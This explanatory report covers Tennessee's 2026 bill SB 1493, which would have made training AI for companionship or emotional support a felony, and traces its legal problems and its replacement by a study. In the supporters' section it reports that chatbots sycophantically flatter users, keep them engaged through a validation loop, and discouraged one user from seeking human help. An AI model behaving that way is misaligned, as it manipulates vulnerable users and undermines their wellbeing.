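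Tennessee was considering such a bill, SB 1580, which concerned AI that poses as a mental health professional. The legal blog Healthcare Law Insights called it "more measured" than HB 1455 because it dealt with conduct that was clearly harmful and could be defined. Even so, LexBlog reported that Senator Bo Watson worried at a committee hearing that the bill's words "develops or deploys" could apply to developers of AI systems and stifle innovation. Massey's bill, SB 1493, was aimed mainly at developers, so anyone who shared Watson's concern had more reason to object to it.

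### The case for the bill

Paul Hebert, who had testified to the state's AI Advisory Council a month before the bill appeared, endorsed it in a Medium post on December 27. He drew on his own use of ChatGPT to criticize how companies design chatbots. He described a "Validation Feedback Loop", in which a chatbot imitates empathy to keep a person engaged and then repeats the person's beliefs back with approval. Hebert, who describes himself as neurodivergent, said the loop had been devastating for him. He wrote that the bill was about accountability, and that when a company designs a system that keeps people engaged during a psychological crisis, this is its business model and not a bug.

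The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei told a U.S. House subcommittee in November 2025 that chatbots tend to flatter users "sycophantically", and that the validation "can feel good, but may not be right", Scripps News reported. In December, the National Association of Attorneys General asked chatbot developers in a letter to adopt policies against outputs that encourage delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). A lawyer quoted in the article took the letter to mean that more than 40 states were looking at the problem and expected companies to fix it.

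Hebert supported the bill, but it did not closely fit his account. The eight acts it covered did not include reinforcing a delusion or prolonging a conversation to keep a user engaged. He did say the chatbot had discouraged him from seeking human help, which comes close to the clause on isolating people from family, friends or caregivers, but a prosecutor would still have had to prove that OpenAI knowingly trained it to do that. In AI Recovery Collective's *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm*, a press release for his support group, Hebert objected to systems built purely for engagement "without adequate safeguards" and denied that he was demonizing the technology. But under the bill as filed, training a companion would have been a felony no matter how good the company's safeguards were.

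Christopher Warner, the cybersecurity expert who spoke to NewsNation, wanted "strict punishments" to deter criminals who use AI to imitate a relative or another trusted person. But a scammer can usually do that with a tool someone else trained, and SB 1493 did not make it a crime to use AI to deceive anyone. The scammer might therefore have escaped the new felony while the tool's developer faced prosecution. Warner's other suggestion, that families agree on a codeword to check who is calling, addresses the danger more directly.

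Students supported the bill too. On Teaching Social Action's *AI Regulation Bill*, a student group demanded that legislators pass the bill and keep both its protections for vulnerable people against AI that simulates mental health professionals and its criminal penalties for those who program AI to encourage suicide or homicide. The group's demands did not mention friendship, voices or emotional support. Griffin, Zinnanti and Vester (2026), three social work students at Belmont University, supported the bill's protections in more general terms. In *AI Regulation Bill*, they praised it as a way to establish accountability for unethical programming and deployment, with particular attention to emotionally vulnerable people. They mistakenly thought lawmakers had passed it on January 14, 2026, the date of its routine second consideration in the Senate.

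*Tennessee Takes On AI*, a favorable essay in the Vanderbilt Political Review, said the five-page bill applied "only to AI developed with the intent to harm" and would not hold back the technology. But the essay listed emotional support and the imitation of human traits among the prohibited acts, and neither required intent to harm. Supporters who read the bill as limited to intentional harm were backing a narrower bill than the one Massey had filed. The essay also welcomed the bill as a ban on negligence in training, although the bill punished only knowing conduct.

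After the death of her daughter Grace Anne, Candis Sparks testified at the legislature that winter for another bill, HB 1951, which concerned coerced suicide. She told a committee that it was "about accountability for predators who exploit vulnerability", according to Hoodline's *Knoxville Mom's Crusade* (2026). HB 1951 would have created a Class D felony with a sentence of up to 12 years. Her testimony is evidence that families wanted criminal penalties for people who drive others to suicide, but it doesn't show that they wanted a felony for training a chatbot to be friendly.

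Clinicians who had warned Congress about chatbots did not argue for anything like the Tennessee ban. In written testimony that did not concern SB 1493, Wei (2025) listed emotional dependence, worsening loneliness and social withdrawal among the risks, and "basic emotional support" among the potential benefits. Torous (2025), in testimony for the same hearing, criticized deceptive marketing and risky products but wrote that AI could become a powerful tool for mental health with the right research and regulation.

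Consumer advocates were promoting a different approach, a model bill that would treat chatbots as products and make companies liable for defects in them. The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote it, and more than 70 organizations had endorsed it. Bloomberg Government named ten states where legislators had introduced the bill or were discussing it with the groups that wrote it, and Tennessee was not one of them. SB 1493 had supporters who cared about the harm, but its long prison term for training had little visible backing from the national groups campaigning on chatbots.

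### How many people use chatbots for company or support

Roberts did not name the survey behind his 72 percent. The Ohio House of Representatives' news page *Ohio bill would prevent people from creating AI models that encourage users* gives a figure of 72 percent from a 2025 report by Common Sense Media, a children's safety group. Supporters of another Tennessee AI bill used a similar number for the opposite purpose, to argue that the state should act. Their press release, quoted in UCBJ's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*, reported that "nearly 3 in 4" American teenagers had used an AI companion. It also cited a poll in which 90 percent of Tennessee voters considered laws to protect children from AI important. Wide use increases both the drawbacks of a ban and the number of people affected by any harm, so the number does not favor either side.

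The 72 percent figure also includes teenagers who tried a companion once, out of curiosity, so it doesn't measure regular companionship. Surveys on emotional support get much lower numbers. In the Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio bill threatens fines for AI chatbots that encourage harm of self*, Tony Coder of the Ohio Suicide Prevention Foundation put the share of teenagers who use AI for emotional or mental health support at 12 percent, close to RAND's one in eight. Wei's estimate to Congress was far higher. In a YouGov survey reported in Pluribus News' *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*, only 11 percent of respondents said they were open to using AI for mental health support.

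| Group | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers, in the surveys Roberts cited | Have used an AI companion at least once | About 72% |
| Teenagers, in the same surveys | Use one several times a month | More than half |
| Teenagers, according to Coder | Use AI for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| People in general, according to Wei | Turn to AI for emotional or psychological guidance | 25 to 50% (an estimate) |
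| YouGov respondents | Are open to using AI for mental health support | 11% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make peace with a sister has sought emotional guidance as Wei defines it, but may well tell a pollster that they would never use AI for mental health. "AI companion" is also a loose term. One respondent may take it to mean an app that simulates a girlfriend, and another a general assistant that is pleasant to talk to.

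The shares are smaller still in companies' own records, because companies count different things. Torous cites an OpenAI report from October 2025 that over a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT containing explicit signs of potential suicidal planning. That is a very large number of people in danger, but well under one percent of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users.

Surveys count people who have ever done something, or who do it occasionally, while usage logs often count conversations. Suppose 100 teenagers each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 12 of them use one conversation to talk about feeling lonely. A survey would correctly find that 12 percent use it for emotional support, and the company's log would correctly show 12 such conversations out of 5,000, or 0.24 percent. Logs also cover only one company's product, and the program that sorts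 them assigns each conversation a subject. It will probably label an evening of algebra homework as homework, even if the conversation includes two sentences about a cruel classmate.

These shares matter less to what the bill covered than Roberts supposed, because the offense depended on how a developer trained a model, not on the proportion of users who wanted comfort from it. A developer normally trains one general assistant for all its users and has to decide how it will answer lonely users, even if they send only one message in a thousand. If the developer deliberately trains the assistant to respond with sympathy, it has knowingly trained it to provide emotional support. Roberts's claim that the bill covered mainstream products therefore holds even on the lowest of these figures. His further claim, that conversational support is among the most common uses of chatbots, needs better evidence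 than the number of teenagers who have tried a companion chatbot.

### Whether developers could have trained companionship out

Roberts argued that developers "cannot meaningfully train models to be conversational while selectively excluding" uses such as companionship, but he cited no test of this. Hebert believed almost the reverse, since a company chooses its business model and could change it. They cannot both be entirely right. A company can hardly be blamed for warmth that is inseparable from conversation, but it can remove any warmth it added to keep people engaged.

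The methods developers use to train refusals are evidence against the absolute form of Roberts's claim. A model can discuss chemistry fluently and still decline to explain how to make a poison, because its developer rewarded such refusals. Raters can likewise give low scores to replies in which the chatbot says it misses the user, begs the user to stay or claims to be in love. A developer can also write training examples in which the chatbot declines to play a girlfriend and asks about the user's friends. Such training should make the unwanted replies rarer, and a developer can check by running the same test conversations before and after it.

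Ordinary kindness is harder to separate, because a model learns it in pretraining and will show it in many situations that no one thought to label as emotional support. A tutor gives a little emotional support when it tells a discouraged student that many people find fractions hard. If raters marked down every such reply, they would probably also make the model a worse tutor. Roberts's argument was stronger here, and so was Gurevich's point about the sieve.

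Even successful training would not guarantee that the behavior had gone. If a developer ran 1,000 test conversations and found no forbidden replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence, or roughly 3,000 forbidden replies in a million similar conversations. This calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the tests, but some users will talk for months, and others will deliberately try to get the old companion back. Some companies have also restricted who can use their products. Bloomberg Government reported that Meta and Character.AI had both barred minors from their chatbots, which works even if the training fails, although the growing number of lawsuits gave them another reason to do it.

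The bill as filed did not require developers to guarantee that a chatbot would never provide companionship. A developer that had honestly tried to train companionship out of a model, and found that a little remained, would have had a good argument that it had not knowingly trained the model to provide it. The replies trained in its place were more difficult. To discourage a lonely user from relying on a chatbot, a developer would probably train it to say it is sorry to hear this and ask whether the user could call a friend. That reply is itself emotional support, so it raised the same conflict as replies to suicidal users.

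A court's order to retrain an AI would have raised the same problem, because the bill included no way to measure whether the retraining had succeeded. It did not specify how many conversations to test, how many consoling replies in a thousand were too many, or whether asking about a user's friends counted as a consoling reply.

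## The legal obstacles the felony would have faced

No court ruled on the bill as filed, because the legislature removed the felony before it could take effect. The only way to judge whether the felony would have survived a legal challenge is to apply existing law to the bill's original text.

A developer could have challenged the felony without waiting for an indictment. In the US Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Colorado counselor sued over a ban on conversion therapy before the state had taken any action against her. The justices allowed the suit, partly because Colorado would not promise not to enforce the ban against her. They also gave no weight to a narrower reading of the law that the state first offered when the case reached them. A company whose staff faced prison could have made a similar case before July 1, 2026, and Tennessee could not have saved the provision by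 offering a narrower reading late in the case.

### Whether a chatbot's words, or its training, are speech

The closest ruling on chatbots and the First Amendment came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. It compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida denied the request on May 21, 2025. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that its chatbot's output was speech.

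Conway's ruling did not settle the question, although Akin Gump's headline suggests it did. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed out that Conway's heading included the words "at this stage". Conway also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, whatever its own rights were. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. FIRE, a free speech group, called her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that it was wrong.

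A later ruling against OpenAI also left the matter unsettled. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to throw out a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the argument the judge rejected was about a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Conway's ruling would have been of limited use to Tennessee in any case, because Garcia was suing over a death under general liability rules that also apply to cars and toys, whereas SB 1493 listed things developers could not train a machine to communicate. A judge might doubt that a chatbot's output is speech and still object to a state deciding what willing adults may hear from it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports an argument that without protection for output, a government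 could order chatbots to recognize only two genders.

Tennessee would presumably have replied that training is conduct, not speech, since it consists of adjusting numbers on a computer. But the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights are a harder case, since nobody can read them the way programmers read code. But the sample replies used in fine-tuning are often ordinary English that a person wrote.

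*Chiles* suggests that calling training "conduct" would not have helped much. The Court said that a state may restrict speech that is integral to a crime, and may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, such as by enforcing a ban on outdoor fires against someone burning a flag. A limit on the electricity a training run may use would resemble the fire ban, but SB 1493 would not. If two companies had run the same procedure on the same computers, only the one whose sample replies were consoling would have committed a felony.

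The comparison is imperfect because the counselor was speaking for herself, while a developer shapes what a machine will later produce. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that leaving decisions to AI might weaken the connection to any human's right to speak. That question is unsettled, but the users' right to listen does not depend on it, so a court would probably have treated the bill as a restriction on speech.

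Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

### Suicide and homicide

The most relevant case for the first prohibited act is *State v. Melchert-Dinkel*, a 2014 Minnesota Supreme Court decision. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. Two of them, one in England and one in Canada, did. Minnesota prosecuted him under a law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting suicide. The court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging but upheld the ban on assisting.

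The court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in preserving life. But suicide was not a crime, so the state could not rely on the exceptions for incitement or for speech that is part of a crime. A ban on encouragement also covered people who merely expressed support for someone's choice. The court treated assistance differently because it is more directly connected to the death. It said that words alone could amount to assistance, for example when they give a person the information needed to carry out a suicide.

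Tennessee's clause covered training AI to "encourage or otherwise support" suicide. A Minnesota ruling had struck down that state's ban on encouraging suicide, and "support" could cover anything from sympathy to practical help. A court that followed Minnesota might have saved the clause by limiting it to practical help, such as instructions. The Raines' allegation that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son is closer to assistance, while the plea to "come home" in Garcia's lawsuit is closer to encouragement. The Minnesota ruling does not bind Tennessee courts, and a judge might well be less tolerant of a product that a company had trained to urge strangers toward death than of one man's messages. Even so, SB 1493, unlike the Minnesota offense, did not require that anyone die.

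SB 1493 would also have faced a problem under *Chiles*, in which the Court called laws that favor one opinion over another an especially serious violation. The bill would have let a developer train a model to argue against suicide in all circumstances, but training one to defend a terminally ill patient's decision to die might have counted as training it to "support" suicide.

The homicide clause would have been easier for the state to defend because homicide is a crime. A chatbot trained to talk its users into killing someone would resemble a person who solicits murder, and the First Amendment does not protect solicitation. But the clause reached beyond solicitation. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A model trained to write a villain's speeches or a defense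 of assassinating tyrants could fall under the bill's phrase "encourage or otherwise support" without meeting that test.

### Posing as a clinician after *Chiles v. Salazar*

In *Chiles*, Colorado relied on the states' long history of regulating medicine. Its 2019 law barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who treats clients only by talking to them, argued that the law controlled what she could say. The lower courts had treated her counseling as professional conduct and asked only whether the law was rational. On March 31, 2026, while SB 1493 still contained the felony, the Supreme Court reversed 8–1 and sent the case back for stricter review.

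Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that professional speech is not a separate category with weaker protection. Colorado's law also favored one viewpoint, because it let counselors affirm a young client's identity but not help the client change it. After that ruling, Tennessee could hardly have argued that its clause on clinicians deserved a more lenient test just because it concerned health care.

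The core of the clause could still be upheld under the decision. The Court listed fraud among the few traditional exceptions to its rules and described licensing laws as rules about who is qualified to practice. A ban on software that claims a license it does not have fits both descriptions and is neutral in medical disputes. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law regulating medical speech without favoring a viewpoint would be a harder case and might not deserve the strictest review. She was thinking of doctors' and counselors' offices, so it is uncertain whether her point extends to software companies.

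The rest of the clause, which covered giving information "as if" the AI were a licensed professional, is harder to defend. It did not require that the information be wrong or that anyone believe a clinician had written it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military medals, so a state may be unable to punish even a plain lie about credentials without some connection to a fraud. In the Colorado case, the state compared its law to malpractice suits, and the Court answered that malpractice plaintiffs must prove an injury, which leaves some room for speech. SB 1493 required no injury for the felony or the fixed award of $150,000.

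### Vagueness

A criminal law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that prosecutors and juries can apply it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly when the law restricts speech.

A chatbot trained to comfort the bereaved clearly provides "emotional support," but a running app that praises a user's first mile might provide it too, and so might a recipe assistant that consoles a user over a failed cake. Almost every statute has some hard cases, and they do not make it void. The problem here is that the bill left the phrase undefined, the hard cases included a great many ordinary products, and the normal minimum sentence was 15 years.

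The clause on friendship is worse, because it depended on what an unspecified individual "would feel". The Supreme Court rejected a similar standard in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971). Cincinnati had made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying" to passersby, and the Court objected that what annoys some people does not annoy others. Likewise, some users grow fond of a program that answers in numbered steps, while others feel nothing for one that declares its love. Tennessee could have asked the court to apply a reasonable-person standard, as judges do in many other areas of law, but there is little agreement about what a reasonable person feels toward a chatbot.

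Supporters could have replied that the word "knowingly", which PPC Land considered central to enforcement, removes much of the vagueness. Supreme Court precedent would have given them good support. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that requiring a particular mental state can reduce a law's vagueness by protecting people who had no fair warning. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it rejected a vagueness challenge to a ban on giving terrorist groups "training" and "expert advice", partly because the law required knowledge.

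If the knowledge requirement applied to every element of the friendship clause, a prosecutor would have had to prove the developer knew that a user would feel as the clause describes, so a company surprised by its users' attachment would have had a defense. The requirement would also have given companies a reason not to survey their users for signs of dependence, because the results could have been used as evidence against them.

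But people can know what they are doing without knowing whether the law forbids it. Someone who has written 500 gentle replies to train a chatbot knows what the replies say but may not know whether a jury would call them emotional support. A "knowingly" requirement helps most when the law clearly defines what it forbids, as with homicide.

### The eight acts from most to least defensible

A Tennessee court can strike out an invalid clause and keep the rest if it concludes that the legislature would have enacted the rest without it. A court might therefore have struck out some of the eight acts and kept others. On speech and vagueness combined, the acts would probably rank as follows.

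| Rank | Training AI to | Best argument for the ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encourage or support homicide | Speech closely tied to a crime can lose its protection | Also covers fiction and abstract argument |
| 2 | Pose as a licensed clinician | A false claim to a license resembles fraud | Also covers accurate information that deceives nobody |
| 3 | Encourage or support suicide | The state has a compelling interest in saving lives | Minnesota's court protected encouragement |
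| 4 | Encourage isolation or ask for sensitive data | Abusers and swindlers do both | Covers honest requests and sound advice |
| 5 | Simulate a human being | Users may mistake a machine for a person | Applies even if the product says it is a machine |
| 6 | Form an emotional relationship or act as a companion | Some users become dependent | Adults may want a companion |
| 7 | Act as a sentient human or invite friendship | Users may be deceived or become dependent | Turns on the feelings of an undefined person |
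| 8 | Provide emotional support | Some users may rely on it instead of seeking help | Bans helpful speech, including crisis responses |

The order in the middle is debatable. A judge who worried mainly about deception might rank the ban on simulating a human being above the ban on isolation and data, which covered two unrelated things. The ban on emotional support belongs at the bottom because it worked against preventing suicide, the state's best reason for the bill. A law with that purpose is not narrowly tailored if it makes it a felony to train a chatbot to comfort a suicidal user.

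The complaint in the National Law Review that the bill covered core features of nearly every major chatbot can also be made as a constitutional argument, called overbreadth. A court may strike down an entire law if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what the state may properly punish. That argument would have been strongest against the last four acts in the table.

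Limiting those four to children would have improved their chances, but courts could still have struck them down. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which Bloomberg Government's article compares to the chatbot suits, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California argued that interactive games affect children more than books do, but its evidence did not persuade the Court.

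### Training in California and training in Memphis

Even if the felony had been valid, Tennessee could have prosecuted only offenses within its jurisdiction. Its criminal code covers offenses committed in the state, including those that begin elsewhere and end in Tennessee. Telephone fraud from another state can qualify because the crime is complete only when the victim in Tennessee loses money. The crime in SB 1493, however, would have been complete once someone had trained the model. A company that did all its training in California would have begun and finished the offense there, even if people in Tennessee later used the chatbot.

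A prosecutor would have had to find some part of the training in Tennessee, perhaps a contractor in Chattanooga who rated replies or an engineer working from home in Franklin. If the company kept training its model on Tennessee users' conversations, the state could have argued that this was enough. A court might not have agreed, since the computers and the people making the decisions would still have been outside Tennessee.

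xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have been in a different position. It has large computing sites in Memphis and has used them to train its Grok models, and the Grok app has offered animated companions since 2025. If xAI fine-tuned such a companion on those machines, at least part of the act took place in Tennessee, wherever its engineers were sitting.

The felony would have been easiest to enforce against xAI, which had invested heavily in Memphis, and hardest against out-of-state companies, including OpenAI. That would have been an odd result for a consumer protection measure. xAI could also have avoided the felony by moving the training a few miles south to Mississippi.

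To cover everyone, Tennessee would have had to apply the felony to training in other states, which raises a question under the Constitution's commerce clause. The clause gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that it also limits what states may do on their own. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. The Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere, and it put most weight on whether a state favors its own businesses over outsiders. The justices disagreed about how far judges may weigh a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits.

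*Ross* would have supported a ban on supplying Tennesseans with a chatbot trained in a forbidden way more than it supported the bill as filed. California regulated pork sales within California, and a farmer who sold no pork there could ignore the law. A Tennessee supply ban would have been much closer to that law, and it would have applied equally to chatbots trained in Memphis and San Francisco. The bill as filed did not mention offering a chatbot to anyone in Tennessee. If applied to training in San Francisco, it would have directly governed conduct in another state, which *Ross* did not approve.

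Civil suits under the bill would have faced the same limit. If training a chatbot in California was not a violation, a family in Knoxville could not have used the bill to sue over it.

### The executive order of December 2025

Littleton filed HB 1455 on December 11, 2025, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI and to act against state laws that conflict with it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits, federal funding and a request to Congress.

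The order gave the attorney general 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws in court. It suggested arguments, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. A felony applied to training in California would have been easy to challenge on interstate commerce grounds.

The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. As far as federal law allowed, states on that list would lose access to any money in BEAD, the federal broadband program, that was not needed for building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting law could keep such a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law during the grant period. Tennessee could have agreed not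 to prosecute anyone under SB 1493, but the bill also gave private people the right to sue for $150,000, and they would not have been party to that agreement.

The order's exception for child safety appears only in the section that told two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress. That section said their draft should not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such exception, so the administration could have sued over a child safety law, or withheld money because of one, without breaching the order's terms.

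SB 1493 would have fit poorly within an exception for child safety, since its prohibitions applied whatever the user's age. A ban on companion chatbots for adults is hard to describe as a child safety protection, even if the bill grew out of worry about teenagers, as supporters could have said and as may be true. An exception could at most have protected the bill as it applied to minors, and a developer that trains one model for everybody cannot easily comply for minors alone.

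In March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress that were more hostile to a bill of this kind. Bos (2026) quoted them in *Letter of Opposition*, written for NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, against another Tennessee bill, SB 2171. According to the letter, the White House wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from burdening the use of AI for things that would be lawful without it. SB 1493 conflicted with both recommendations, since training is part of AI development and consoling someone is lawful when a person does it.

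Bos argued that even the child safety rules in SB 2171 did not qualify for the exception, because they applied only to AI companies and the recommendations exempted only general laws protecting children. The executive order itself contains no such limit, and NetChoice represents companies that would have had to comply with the rules. But if the administration shared Bos's view, rewriting SB 1493 to cover only children would not have removed the federal threat.

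### Federal preemption as of December 2026

A year after the order, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the main attempts to override them as the executive order, the White House recommendations and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC voted in July to seek comment on its view that federal law can implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

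The lawsuits over Colorado's act have not settled the matter either. xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law based on notices. Tennessee might have faced the same choice between defending its law and weakening it, with xAI as an obvious plaintiff. The threat of litigation remains, since in November the Justice Department created a larger AI task force that absorbed the unit suing states (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*).

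The proposals in Congress would have affected the felony differently. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a June draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A felony for training a model closely fits that description. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and it preserved state protections for minors. A ban on training companion chatbots falls outside those three areas, so it would probably have survived.

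In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum that would go further in the states' favor by leaving more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast expected the argument to continue in the Democratic House that takes office in January 2027, and said it was unclear who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". The emotional support clause would be hard to judge, because it would have protected some users from dependence but denied comfort to others.

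## How the legislature replaced the felony with a study, January to May 2026

Neither chamber of the Tennessee legislature voted to pass the felony. Committees in both chambers recommended the bill with amendments, but it did not reach a floor vote until April 23, 2026. That was the last day of the session, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's overview, *The 114th Tennessee General Assembly Adjourns Sine Die* (2026). That day, the Senate replaced the bill's whole text with a study, and the House then replaced that study with a different one.

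### The committee votes

The Senate Judiciary Committee voted on SB 1493 almost ten weeks after the bill's routine second consideration on January 14. According to PRIA's list of actions, the committee scheduled the bill for March 23, postponed it by a day, and then recommended it 7–0, with two members present but not voting. Members can withhold support this way without opposing a bill, and the list does not give the two members' reasons.

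The next day, March 25, the House Criminal Justice Subcommittee voted 8–0 to recommend HB 1455. The full Judiciary Committee postponed the bill twice before recommending it 21–0 on April 14. No member of any committee voted against either version.

HB 1455 also gained sponsors. PRIA's final list has 12 cosponsors, including Karen Camper. Ten are Republicans and two are Democrats. Two of the Republicans, Jason Zachary and Ryan Williams, had their own AI bills. Most of the 12 joined after early April, when BillTrack50's tracker page *TN HB1455* listed only four sponsors, including Littleton. Some signed on as late as April 23, so being on the list does not show that a cosponsor wanted the felony.

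### The amendments that never took effect

All three committees recommended the bill on condition that the chamber amend it. In Tennessee, a committee can only propose an amendment, and the original text stands until the full chamber adopts the amendment. The felony therefore remained in the official text of SB 1493 until April 23, even though the committees had agreed to replace it.

The Senate committee probably recommended the first Senate amendment, SA0915. It has the lowest number, and BillTrack50 already listed it in early April. The trackers identify it only by number, and LegiList's summary describes only the amendments that the chambers adopted. SA0915 may have removed the felony, shortened the list of eight acts, reduced the penalty or merely corrected the exemptions. The 7–0 vote doesn't show which, because members might have voted for any of these.

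A second Senate amendment, SA1070, followed, and trackers do not describe it either. BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* lists one fiscal memo for SA1070 and two for SA0915. The second SA0915 memo is numbered close to the SA1070 memo, which suggests that legislative staff reviewed SA0915's cost again later in the session.

The House eventually withdrew three amendments: HA1146, HA1207 and HA1257. FastDemocracy lists a fiscal memo only for HA1207. That amendment's drafting number, 18265, is four higher than the number of an amendment to another bill that the House passed on April 21. If the drafters number their work in order, someone was still preparing alternatives for HB 1455 in the last days of the session. The trackers do not describe any of the three amendments, which could have proposed competing studies, milder crimes or something else.

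### Two rewrites in one day

The Senate postponed its vote from April 22 to April 23, when it dropped SA0915 and SA1070, adopted a third amendment, SA1113, and passed the bill 27–0. SA1113 replaced the felony, the civil suit and all eight prohibitions with a study by the Tennessee Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council.

According to LegiList, the council would have examined the dangers that AI and constant access to online content pose to the state and its children, possible protections, and how other states regulate AI and such access. It could have asked outside specialists for information. By December 31, 2026, it would have sent a report with recommendations for legislation to the two speakers and the commerce committees. In LegiList's description, the amendment would "establish" the council, but a state council with nearly the same name already existed, and Paul Hebert had testified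 to it the previous November. The amendment may have given that council a new task or a new legal basis.

When the bill reached the House, members substituted it for HB 1455 so that both chambers could finish work on a single bill. They withdrew the three earlier House amendments, adopted a fourth, HA1260, and passed the bill 88–0. HA1260 moved the study from the council to TACIR, added the governor to the report's recipients, and extended the deadline by a month, to January 31, 2027. The extension matters a little because the legislature normally convenes in the second week of January. Members would have had the report before the 2027 session under the Senate's deadline, but the House's later date means they may have to file bills before they see it.

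Shortly before the session ended, the Senate accepted the House version by 26–4. The Senate's own version had no felony in it either, so the four opponents were not directly voting to restore it. They may have preferred the advisory council, distrusted TACIR or seen no need for a study. FastDemocracy lists two other House roll calls, of 89–0 and 81–7, but does not show what members were voting on. The seven who voted no did not oppose the bill on its final House vote.

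The governor received the bill on May 11, and it took effect when he signed it on May 22.

### What Public Chapter 1066 requires

The House amendment, which became the act, "describes seven components of the study", according to LegiList, which does not list them. After reviewing the act, TACIR's staff wrote a research plan that reduces the assignment to three questions: how large the risks are, how they arise from the nature of AI models and the way people use them, and which ways of reducing them would be most effective and practical.

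These questions are broader than the bill as filed, which would have regulated training. A study of how people use chatbots could equally lead to rules on age checks, warnings or crisis referrals. But the study's focus is narrower in one respect, because TACIR's staff titled their plan "AI and Child Safety" and put children and youth first, while the felony would also have applied to chatbots for adults. The plan leaves open whether the commission will recommend a crime.

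Public Chapter 1066 imposes no duty on developers, so a company in Tennessee may train a companion chatbot as it could before May 22, subject to other laws. The official one-line summary is easy to misread because it ends with a statement that the act "amends" four titles of the state code, including the criminal title. That statement comes from the bill's caption, which the legislature kept when it replaced the rest of the text.

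### The other chatbot bills of 2026

TACIR counted four chatbot bills in the session, including SB 1493. A fifth, SB 1815, dealt partly with chatbots at first, but that part was later removed.

| Bill | What it would have done as filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1493 / HB 1455 | Made eight kinds of AI training a Class A felony | Became a TACIR study, Public Chapter 1066 |
| SB 1580 / HB 1470 | Barred presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | Became law with that ban, Public Chapter 647 |
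| SB 1700 / HB 1946 | Restricted chatbots for minors and required suicide protocols | Became a TACIR study, Public Chapter 1082 |
| SB 2171 / HB 1898 | Required safety plans and incident reports from large AI companies | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| SB 1815 / HB 1951 | Made it a felony to encourage suicide, with a clause for owners of AI systems | Became law without the AI clause, Public Chapter 1098 |

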